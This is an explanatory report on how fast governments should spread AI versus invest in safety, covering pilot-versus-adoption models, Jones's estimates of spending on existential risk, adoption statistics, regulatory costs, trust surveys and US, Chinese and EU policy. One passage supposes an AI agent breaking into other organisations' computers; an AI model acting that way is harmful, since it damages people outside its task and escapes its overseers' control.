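Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to start slowly holds only if adoption is hard to reverse and people can learn about the technology while they wait. If hospitals could stop using a tool at any time without loss, a planner who expected it to do more good than harm would have no reason to delay its use while a laboratory studied it.

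The realistic way to learn about a harm depends on the kind of harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response. Generative AI makes it harder to assess students and might demotivate them, but over some years it might also give them personal tuition. A short trial might pick up the first effect and miss the second. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) therefore favours running small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than pausing.

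His model also implies that, when adoption is reversible and people learn by use, paying for defences weakens the argument for adopting AI quickly to learn about its harms. A government that has already reduced those harms, for example by protecting hospitals' computers, gains less from finding out early whether AI is harmful. Defences may still justify fast adoption, because they make it safer overall.

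Governments can also affect how easily adoption can be reversed. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where early military needs shaped the choice of reactor and made it hard to switch to designs that might have been safer. He suggests funding research on several kinds of AI, even if one dominates the market, so that there are alternatives. On a smaller scale, a hospital can keep its old record system working for a few years so that it can switch back.

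### A worked example

An invented example helps show when a trial is worth the delay. A health ministry can use a new AI tool for two periods. Using it in every hospital yields a benefit of 10 per period. There is a 10% chance that the tool is dangerous. If it is, each hospital suffers a one-off, irreversible loss when it first uses the tool. These losses total L if all hospitals use the tool, and proportionately less if fewer do.

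Adopting the tool everywhere at once brings the ministry 20 in benefits and an expected loss of 10% of L, so it is worth 20 − 0.1L.

Instead, the ministry could first try the tool in 5% of hospitals for one period. Suppose this pilot reveals whether the tool is safe. The pilot yields 0.5 in benefits. If the tool is safe, which has a 90% chance, every hospital uses it in the second period for a benefit of 10, which adds 9 on average. If it is dangerous, the ministry drops it. Only 5% of hospitals were exposed, so the expected loss is 10% of 5% of L, or 0.005L. Piloting is therefore worth 9.5 − 0.005L.

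Piloting gives up 10.5 in benefits and avoids an expected loss of 0.095L, so it is the better choice once L exceeds about 110, which is 11 times the yearly benefit if each period is a year. The ministry should therefore skip the pilot for a tool whose worst outcome is a few months of bad notes, but a pilot may well be worth it for a tool that might expose every patient's records.

Now suppose that the ministry learns nothing from the pilot, perhaps because the harm takes ten years to appear. It still believes that there is a 10% chance of danger. If it goes ahead in the second period, the other 95% of hospitals face the risk that the pilot was meant to protect them from. The plan is then worth 10.5 − 0.1L, which is 9.5 less than immediate adoption whatever L is, because the ministry has lost most of a period's benefits without avoiding any harm.

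| Loss L | Adopt at once | Pilot that reveals the truth | Pilot that reveals nothing, then full use | Never adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 9.25 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 150 | 5 | 8.75 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 500 | −30 | 7 | −39.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −180 | −0.5 | −189.5 | 0 |

Running an uninformative pilot and then stopping is worth 0.5 − 0.005L. That is positive only when L is below 100, and in that range immediate adoption is worth at least 10. So a pilot that teaches nothing is never the best choice, whatever the value of L. If the possible loss is big enough to worry about, the ministry should refuse the tool until it finds another way to learn.

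Laboratory research might be that other way. If researchers could discover the truth in one period without any hospital using the tool, waiting for them would be worth 9, which is better than the pilot whenever L is above 100. If they couldn't, waiting would be as useless as the uninformative pilot.

The example also assumes that a pilot in 5% of hospitals causes at most 5% of the loss. That is reasonable for wrong notes, but not for an AI agent that can break into other organisations' computers, because one copy might do most of the damage. If the pilot exposes everybody to the full loss, it is worth 9.5 − 0.1L and never beats immediate adoption, however much it reveals.

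### How much a pilot reveals

Real pilots are likely to reveal something, but not everything. With L at 150, the ministry's pilot is better than immediate adoption if it has at least a 58% chance of revealing the truth.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that the chance of a release being informative equals (users / κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which it is certain to be informative and α is a number between 0 and 1. When α is low, a small release is almost as likely to be informative as a large one. If certainty requires the whole population, a pilot with 5% of users has a 74% chance of being informative when α is 0.1, but only a 22% chance when α is 0.5. The ministry should run the pilot in the first case and not in the second. Nobody knows α for any AI product, and it probably differs between harms. A handful of doctors can tell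 that a tool writes clumsy notes, but a small trial would miss a fault that affects one patient in 50,000.

A ministry should also be careful not to declare a tool safe because a small pilot found no harm. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the economy using AI, so a pilot that covers 5% of the economy and finds no harm lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to about 9.5%.

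Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages. A regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or require a limited one, and then uses the results to allow or withdraw the product. A tax on expected harm would be simpler, but it works badly when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't tell by how much. They quote Sam Altman as saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". Their approach also relies on learning from use, but starts with fewer people. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Regulatory sandboxes are based on the same idea.

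Some harms appear only after a technology has been in use for some time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning over time, and note that a side effect may become visible only after enough time has passed. If AI note-taking slowly makes doctors worse at noticing what matters in a consultation, a one-month trial in every hospital would miss the decline, and so would ten years of laboratory work on the software. A trial in some hospitals over several years might find it.

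Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a technology may spread in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. A ministry might let 5% of hospitals use a tool this year and 20% next year, then raise or freeze the limit depending on what happens. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows, or how much of the harm it ignores. They prove that such a cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case across all the possibilities they consider. They assume that a technology can't shrink once it has spread, so the argument for a cap is weaker for a tool that hospitals can easily drop. They also leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it.

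A slower rollout can give a country time to repair harms as well as discover them. The same model can include this by assuming that harms become harder to repair as use grows. But somebody has to do the repairs during that time, so the value of going slowly depends partly on how much the country spends on safety.

### What reducing the risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of national income people should spend to make it less likely to kill them. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think AI's risk is at least as large.

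US government agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 or 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time at 5 to 10% of income a year.

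That would be the right amount only if money could remove the whole risk. Jones therefore derives a rule that includes how well spending works. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal three numbers multiplied together:

- The effectiveness of spending. He first assumes, cautiously, that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, which gives 0.01.
- The risk itself, 1%.
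- The value of a life measured in years of consumption. $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

The product is 1.8%, so even cautious numbers justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

The full model's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction, which would happen at a single point ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it, and each further dollar would do less than the one before. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP, or about $13,000 per American, every year for the decade. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

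Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
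| Twenty years until the danger, not ten | 10.2% |
| Counting as many future people as are alive now | 29.5% |

If safety spending is very effective, the best share to spend on it is slightly lower, because less is needed. Counting future generations raises that share a great deal, but the case for spending more doesn't depend on them. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

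To account for several uncertainties, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 33% is not the probability that safety spending is a waste. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best amount was zero in only 13% of runs.

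In Jones's model, the best choice would be to spend nothing on safety if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were five times less effective. Neither assumption is unreasonable. Castro, who thinks there is no record from which to calculate the odds of extinction, could accept Jones's mathematics and still reject the 1% figure.

Decades of research support the estimate of the value of a life, and halving that value still leaves a best share of 8.3%. The risk estimate relies only on expert opinion. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so 1% is low by comparison. There is no data on how effective the spending would be. The comparison with COVID-19 doesn't help here, because people in 2020 knew that staying at home would reduce infections, and there is no equally obvious way to turn $13,000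 per person into safer AI.

The same kind of reasoning can also favour speed, because people may die as a result of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Considering only people alive today, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to move quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. His result depends on the hope that superintelligence would greatly lengthen lives, an effect nobody has measured either. Jones avoids the issue by asking only about safety spending, which needn't slow AI down.

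### How productive safety research is

When a regulator sets the pace of frontier development, Jones's question about how effective spending is becomes a question about how effective extra time is. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra months help only if safety research uses them to improve protection, and that nobody has measured how fast it does so.

Gan supposes that a regulator promises to keep the chance of catastrophe to about 1% a month at most, and to delay each new level of capability by no more than 12 months so that a rival country can't catch up. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from data. In this scenario, the most advanced model without protection would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with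 all of a laboratory's computers working on it, the research takes at least 17 months. That fits within the 30 months allowed for development, which would take 18 months at full speed plus the 12-month delay.

If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the job takes 34 months and the regulator can't keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57% of the assumed productivity, and a practical plan needs somewhat more. A government that made both promises would risk breaking at least one if research proved less productive than that.

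In Gan's main plan, the laboratory works only on safety at first and then repeats its normal development schedule. Its total computing power has kept growing, so the schedule now takes a smaller share of its computers, and the rest can continue with safety work. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, even if research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Because the laboratory stops serving customers while it works only on safety, they lose all of the first two years' value and 13% of the value over five years.

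In this scenario, a pause removes only the danger of building a stronger model. Models already in use can still do harm, and a slower schedule keeps each one the newest model for longer. A pause without safety research could therefore leave people exposed for longer and no better protected afterwards.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce what customers lose from caution. If a regulator knew that the research was as productive as the scenario assumes, the first stage could last 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value instead of 13%.

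## How fast AI is spreading, and whether safety rules slow it

How cautious a country can be depends partly on how fast AI is spreading anyway and on what holds it back. People who want to spread AI first often say that safety rules delay adoption, while those who want to fund safety often answer that rules build trust and that people who trust AI will adopt it. Researchers have data on parts of both claims, but most of it covers other technologies or comes from asking people what they would do.

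### What counts as use

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI* that recent estimates of how many firms use AI differ by more than a factor of ten. The estimates often differ because the surveys count different things.

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. Then the Bureau asked about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. A hospital that used AI only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Use has kept growing since the change. The figures may soon become hard to compare again, because a presidential order has renamed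 the technology. Since 19 October the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

Other sources give much higher figures for firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) draws on payments data from Ramp, which issues corporate cards. The data cover only Ramp's customers and leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries whether their firms used AI, and the share that said yes was almost four times the Census figure for the same winter. Part of the gap probably comes from who answered. Most American businesses are tiny, and many small ones tell the Census Bureau that AI isn't applicable to them.

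Surveys of individuals vary in the same way. In June 2025, 57% of Americans said somebody in their household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that the share of people who said they had used a language model in the past week had risen by 13 percentage points since early 2025. Far fewer people use AI almost every day, but their share grew from 8% to 19% between March and August 2026, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

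The table also includes Census figures from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and a European figure that Brookings cites.

| Who | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | A language model in the past week | 65% (May 2026) | Rainie and Anderson |
| US adults | AI on at least six days a week | 19% (August 2026) | Edelman |
| US businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% (early October 2026) | Kent Applied |
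| US businesses with 250 or more employees | The same, averaged over six surveys | 40.7% (October 2026) | Willison |
| Ramp's business customers | Paying for an AI product or service | Over 50% (September 2026) | FRED Blog |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Any active use | 69% (winter 2025–26) | Yotzov and colleagues |
| EU firms with 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | 20% (2025) | Brookings |

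Figures for governments are older and cruder. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, a 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office, reported that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI for 2024, nearly twice as many as the year before. Uses of generative AI grew from 32 to 282. An entry may be a small pilot or a system that serves a whole department, so the count shows that officials were trying more uses of AI, but not how much of their work had changed.

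### Wide use and shallow change

Most firms that use AI have not changed much yet. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years. In the Census survey of the same winter, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on their number of employees. Among small firms in an OECD survey, 61% used AI but 76% were still early-stage adopters, according to Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs*. Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin (2026) found in *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* that most bought products off the shelf.

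Factories went through a long stage like this with electricity. In 1899, 17 years after Edison's first central station opened, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the overhead shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, which saved some fuel. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest.

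The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of work tasks that people do with its help. That share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). So AI got roughly as far in about three years from the launch of ChatGPT as electric motors got in 17. The comparison is rough, because a factory owner had to buy and wire a motor, whereas an employee can open a chatbot in a browser, and a task done with AI's help may be only slightly quicker than before. Still, AI seems to have got through the early stage several times faster than electricity. These figures don't show whether organisations will also reorganise their work several times faster. For example, a hospital could give every doctor an AI note-taking tool but keep the same appointments, referral forms and staff rotas.

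Todd scored AI forecasts made over the previous 18 months, some by Todd and the rest by experts, professional forecasters and company leaders. Almost everyone had expected too little. The largest errors were about what AI models can do. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. By September 2026 it had solved 94%. The errors about use were smaller. Most forecasters expected people to do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would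 not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Faster invention has therefore not changed the economy equally fast. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the economic effects will take decades, but the evidence is still early. The executives answered before near-daily use jumped in 2026, and they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. Surveys of this kind may also miss new firms that organise their work around AI from the start, as some of the first fully electric factories did with electricity.

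Results from particular tasks are also inconclusive. Brookings describes a field study in which customer-support staff with an AI tool resolved 15% more issues per hour, with the largest gains among novices. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but the tools were from early 2025 and far weaker than today's.

### What firms say holds them back

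The OECD, the Boston Consulting Group and the business school INSEAD conducted the most detailed survey of obstacles to AI adoption, questioning 840 firms with at least 50 employees in the seven G7 countries. Half were manufacturers and half provided information and communication technology (ICT), with 30 firms from each country for each combination of size and sector. All of them already used AI, on average in almost six of eleven possible ways, such as product design or detecting defects. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what hinders firms that have never used AI.

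Firms could name any of eight obstacles that had limited their use of AI in the past year:

- **Cost and returns.** Difficulty in estimating the return on the investment was the most common obstacle, for 62% of manufacturers and 56% of ICT firms. About 40% lacked outside finance, though large firms had less trouble.
- **Data.** Concerns about privacy, data protection or security limited 55% of manufacturers and 57% of ICT firms.
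- **Skills.** About half had difficulty retraining staff, and 45% of manufacturers and 34% of ICT firms had staff who were reluctant to adopt AI. In a separate question, nearly a fifth said they had trouble working out which skills to look for in new recruits.
- **Rules.** About 40% did not know what the legal consequences would be if their AI caused damage. A similar share could not find enough cloud services that guaranteed security and compliance.

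Rules matter in this list, but mainly because firms don't know what the law requires. The survey did not include the cost of complying with AI rules as a possible answer, so it can't show how much that cost slows firms. Some of the concerns about data may come from existing privacy law, and others from fear of a leak. When asked directly, 88% of firms favoured regulation that would establish clear accountability for the use of AI. A hospital might well buy a note-taking tool sooner if it knew whether the hospital or the manufacturer would have to pay if the tool recorded a wrong dosage.

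American firms reported the fewest problems on five of the eight obstacles, but they also used AI in the fewest ways, 4.9 on average. French firms, under much stricter data protection rules, used it in 6.4. The sample does not represent either country's firms, so these figures are weak evidence for or against lighter regulation.

The survey is also limited by its date, because the OECD and its partners ran it between November 2022 and January 2023, just as ChatGPT was coming out. A firm that can now pay monthly for a language model may need less finance and fewer specialists, but it probably finds the return no easier to estimate. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* reports similar answers from interviews with 19 organisations that help firms adopt AI. They said that managers often could not see which of their problems AI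 would solve, and that managers underestimated how much they would have to reorganise. The organisations also mentioned uncertainty about regulation, which a government can reduce by finishing its rules as well as by abandoning them.

### What rules have cost elsewhere

Estimates of what the EU AI Act will cost are forecasts, and they vary enormously. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it expected the supplier of a high-risk system worth about €170,000 to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5% to 9% of the price in total. If the system needed human oversight, the organisation using it would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which over five years would exceed the supplier's total cost. A hospital considering such a system would therefore have to budget for staff time as well as any increase in price.

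In the same year, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at the think tank CEPS, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that this assumed companies did none of the required work already. A firm that already tests its products and keeps records would pay much less. Nobody could check either figure against experience at the time, and legislators later changed the law substantially.

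The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has been in force since May 2018, so economists can measure what happened after it. Most of them compare European firms with similar American ones before and after that date, and attribute any new gap to the law:

- Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that young European technology firms then made fewer deals with investors than American ones, and raised less money in each.
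- Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud provider. European firms came to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing than comparable American firms, as though data had become 20% more expensive.
- Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones.

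These studies are good evidence that a broad rule can hold back investment and the use of data, but the size of the effect is less certain. If the law led investors to move money from Europe to America, the comparison counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The studies also measure what firms and users lost more fully than what people gained in privacy, and some of the missing apps may have collected far more data than they needed.

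These numbers don't apply directly to AI safety. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, including dental practices. A duty to test the most capable models before release applies to only a handful of laboratories. It adds no paperwork for a hospital that later uses one of those models, although it may delay the hospital's access. Rules for organisations that use AI in hiring, lending or medicine are much more like the GDPR, and are the most likely to slow adoption in small firms without a legal department.

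So far there is no obvious sign that Europe's stricter approach has kept its firms from trying AI. About 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used it in 2025, compared with about 18% of American firms near the end of that year, according to Census data. But the American figure includes the smallest businesses, the survey questions differ, and most of the AI Act's duties did not yet apply. The *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), a G7 document, warns that such national surveys are hard to compare. A very large effect of regulation on basic use would probably still show up in these figures, but a moderate effect, or one on more ambitious uses, could easily go unnoticed.

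### Whether trust brings adoption

Some supporters of safety work argue instead that people will adopt AI more readily if they can see that somebody is checking it. The largest survey on the subject seems to offer some support for this. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust a system with safeguards such as human oversight or independent checks. People in emerging economies trusted and used AI more than people in rich countries.

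None of this shows that trust causes use. People who use AI a lot may come to trust it because it has worked well for them. Something else, such as optimism about a growing economy, may raise both. And people who say a safeguard would make them more willing to trust a product may not end up buying it.

Trends in use over time do not fit the claim well. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in 2022, trust fell and worry rose while use grew. The United States shows the same pattern. In a recent Pew survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults, who are among the heaviest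 users of chatbots, are the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves. USAFacts reports that 35% of people lived in a household that used AI to find information, but only 14% trusted what it told them. The alarm of September 2026 did not visibly stop businesses from using AI either, since the Census figure for the end of that month was still well above its level of the previous winter. These figures can't rule out that use would have grown even faster if people had trusted AI more.

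Distrust may matter more when somebody else chooses the tool. A person who doubts a chatbot can use it for recipes and ignore its medical advice, but a patient can't easily opt out of a hospital's software, and may complain, refuse consent or vote against the minister responsible. England's care.data programme, which was to collect patients' records from family doctors for planning and research, closed in 2016 after many people objected to how the health service would share their data. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) finds that many people use AI for questions about health and budgeting but want lawmakers to rein it in.

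Brookings suggests that shared standards could speed up firms' AI purchases because buyers would have less to check themselves, but it finds that the support for this is mostly conceptual. Sales figures don't provide stronger evidence. Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, became the AI provider with the most paying businesses in Ramp's data during 2026, but it also sells popular programming tools, so its success doesn't show that customers were paying for safety.

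More trust in AI isn't always better. In the Melbourne survey, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking it, and more than half had made mistakes because of it. A safety label that made doctors stop reading their AI-written notes would increase adoption but might also lead to more wrong dosages.

A health ministry could learn much more from a fairly simple experiment. It could pay for independent tests of several comparable note-taking tools and share the results first with a randomly chosen half of its hospitals. A year later, it could compare which tools the two groups had bought and how often their doctors corrected the notes. If the hospitals with the results adopted more tools, the ministry would have measured an effect of safety work on adoption. The tests would still have been worth paying for if those hospitals adopted fewer tools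 because the tests had found serious faults.

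## How governments combine promotion and protection

The United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all promote AI and take some steps to address its risks. They differ in how much adoption they aim for, what they legally require of developers, which officials are responsible for each goal, and how much they changed their policies in 2025 and 2026.

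Legal requirements on developers protect very different things. One law might require a company to test whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, while another might require it to label AI-made pictures or stop its chatbot from criticising the ruling party. Governments often call all of these safety rules, but only the testing requirement addresses the dangers that prompted the warnings of September 2026.

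### The United States

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommends more than 90 actions, in July 2025. The Action Plan takes roughly Ding's view of adoption, that slow uptake in large, established organisations holds the country back more than any shortage of good models. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try products under supervision with some rules relaxed, and projects to measure how much AI raises productivity in fields such as health care and farming. It sets no target for the share of firms that should use AI.

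The plan is hostile to regulation. As Kraus recounts, one section is headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and its authors think AI is too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". But the plan also contains a fair amount of safety work:

- DARPA, the military's research agency, would fund research on interpretability, on keeping AI systems under control and on making them harder to attack.
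- CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons.
- Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers.
- Agencies would include AI failures in their plans for responding to cyber incidents.

None of these items requires AI developers to do anything. The DNA rule comes closest to a binding duty, but it applies to biology laboratories and their suppliers. Someone who prioritizes spreading AI could support the whole list, as Castro supports similar research.

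Federal agencies have firmer obligations than developers do. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the guidance that Mittelsteadt had commented on in draft. The office told agencies to adopt AI faster but kept minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, including testing before use, an assessment of likely effects and human oversight, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. A federal veterans' hospital may therefore have to test an AI tool that its developer had no federal duty to test.

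The White House leads on both promotion and protection, and the Department of Commerce houses CAISI. According to Kraus, when the administration renamed the office in 2025, it also assigned it to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI therefore tests the companies' models and also defends their commercial interests abroad. In 2026 officials became more willing to intervene. They used export controls to hold back particular models and agreed to a voluntary accord with the laboratories, but developers still had no general federal duty to test their models.

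### The preemption bargain

American states have passed their own AI laws, partly because Congress has not. *Preemption* means a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. The Senate removed that proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

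Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a bill that would override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In return, the bill would add federal provisions on the safety of frontier models and provide for monitoring of AI's effects on workers. It would also give a permanent legal basis to CAISI and to a national programme that provides researchers with computing power and data. Congress had not passed the draft by early December 2026.

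Both sides of this bargain give something up. Companies that sell software in all fifty states would like one set of rules, and small companies without legal departments would probably gain the most. People worried about frontier AI would get duties that apply to every American laboratory, regardless of state. In exchange, states would lose the power to act when Congress doesn't.

Whether the trade is a good one depends a lot on which state laws it removes. Suppose one state requires AI companies to report a serious accident within three days and another within two weeks. A single federal deadline would make compliance easier, and the public would lose very little. But suppose a state requires hospitals to tell patients when AI has drafted a message from their doctor. If the bill overrode that requirement, a federal rule about testing frontier models would not give those patients any comparable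 protection. Roll Call's phrase "many state AI laws" could include both kinds of law.

A federal law can also set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Amodei supported something like a ceiling in June 2026 but a floor in November. A ceiling gives companies more certainty, but it is risky for a technology that changes every few months, because Congress rarely revises its laws. Winter and Bullock's worry about a long gap applies less to a bill that creates federal rules as soon as it overrides state ones, but it still applies to dangers the drafters fail to foresee.

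The bargain also depends on a capable agency. States would give up working laws in return for a regulator that may be too small to replace them. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI. Obernolte himself called the bill's funding "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities, and he offered and then withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

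### China

China has the most ambitious adoption targets. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI Plus initiative. The targets are a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for AI agents, AI-equipped devices and similar products, and an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

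The State Council did not define the penetration rate, so officials will have considerable freedom to decide whether they have succeeded. China may reach 70% without much change in how people work if every recent phone with a built-in assistant counts, but the target is extremely demanding if a factory counts only when AI agents run part of its production. American estimates of business use differ severalfold because they also define use differently. The targets still give local officials a reason to promote AI, since Beijing judges them partly on national priorities.

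China also has binding rules, some of them older than the EU's. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow interim measures. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard, companies should prepare by writing at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and putting a sample to the model, which should give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The risks include threats to the political system, discrimination, breaches of privacy and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-made content.

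China requires registration before a model's release, which makes its system stricter in one way than anything in Europe or America. But most of the test questions check what a model will say to an ordinary user, so a model could pass and still be very good at finding flaws in a hospital's software. The safety framework that Chinese authorities revised in September 2025 does cover dangers such as loss of human control and help with weapons, but it is guidance and has no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to monitor AI risks better, but doesn't give developers a detailed test to pass.

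The interim measures also exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to the public. A hospital that uses a model only to draft its own doctors' notes probably doesn't have to register it, but a company offering medical advice through a chatbot does. The exemption suits a government that wants AI in factories and offices but also wants to control what the public reads. Companies seem able to complete the registration too, since 346 generative AI services had done so by March 2025.

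China divides responsibility for promoting AI and regulating it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, coordinates AI Plus, while the Cyberspace Administration enforces most of the rules on public services. A division like this gives each aim an advocate within the government, but it doesn't settle which aim takes priority when they conflict.

### The European Union

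The EU has both a numerical goal for adoption and the broadest AI law. In 2022 it set a goal for 75% of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A firm that only keeps its files in the cloud counts, so the EU could meet the goal with little use of AI. The more specific Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages organisations to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, picks out sectors such as health care, manufacturing and farming, and turns existing advice centres for small firms into places where those firms can try AI.

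The AI Act regulates according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The law puts stricter duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit. Most other systems have light obligations or none. A tool that only drafts a doctor's notes may not be high-risk, but one that proposes a diagnosis probably counts as a high-risk medical device.

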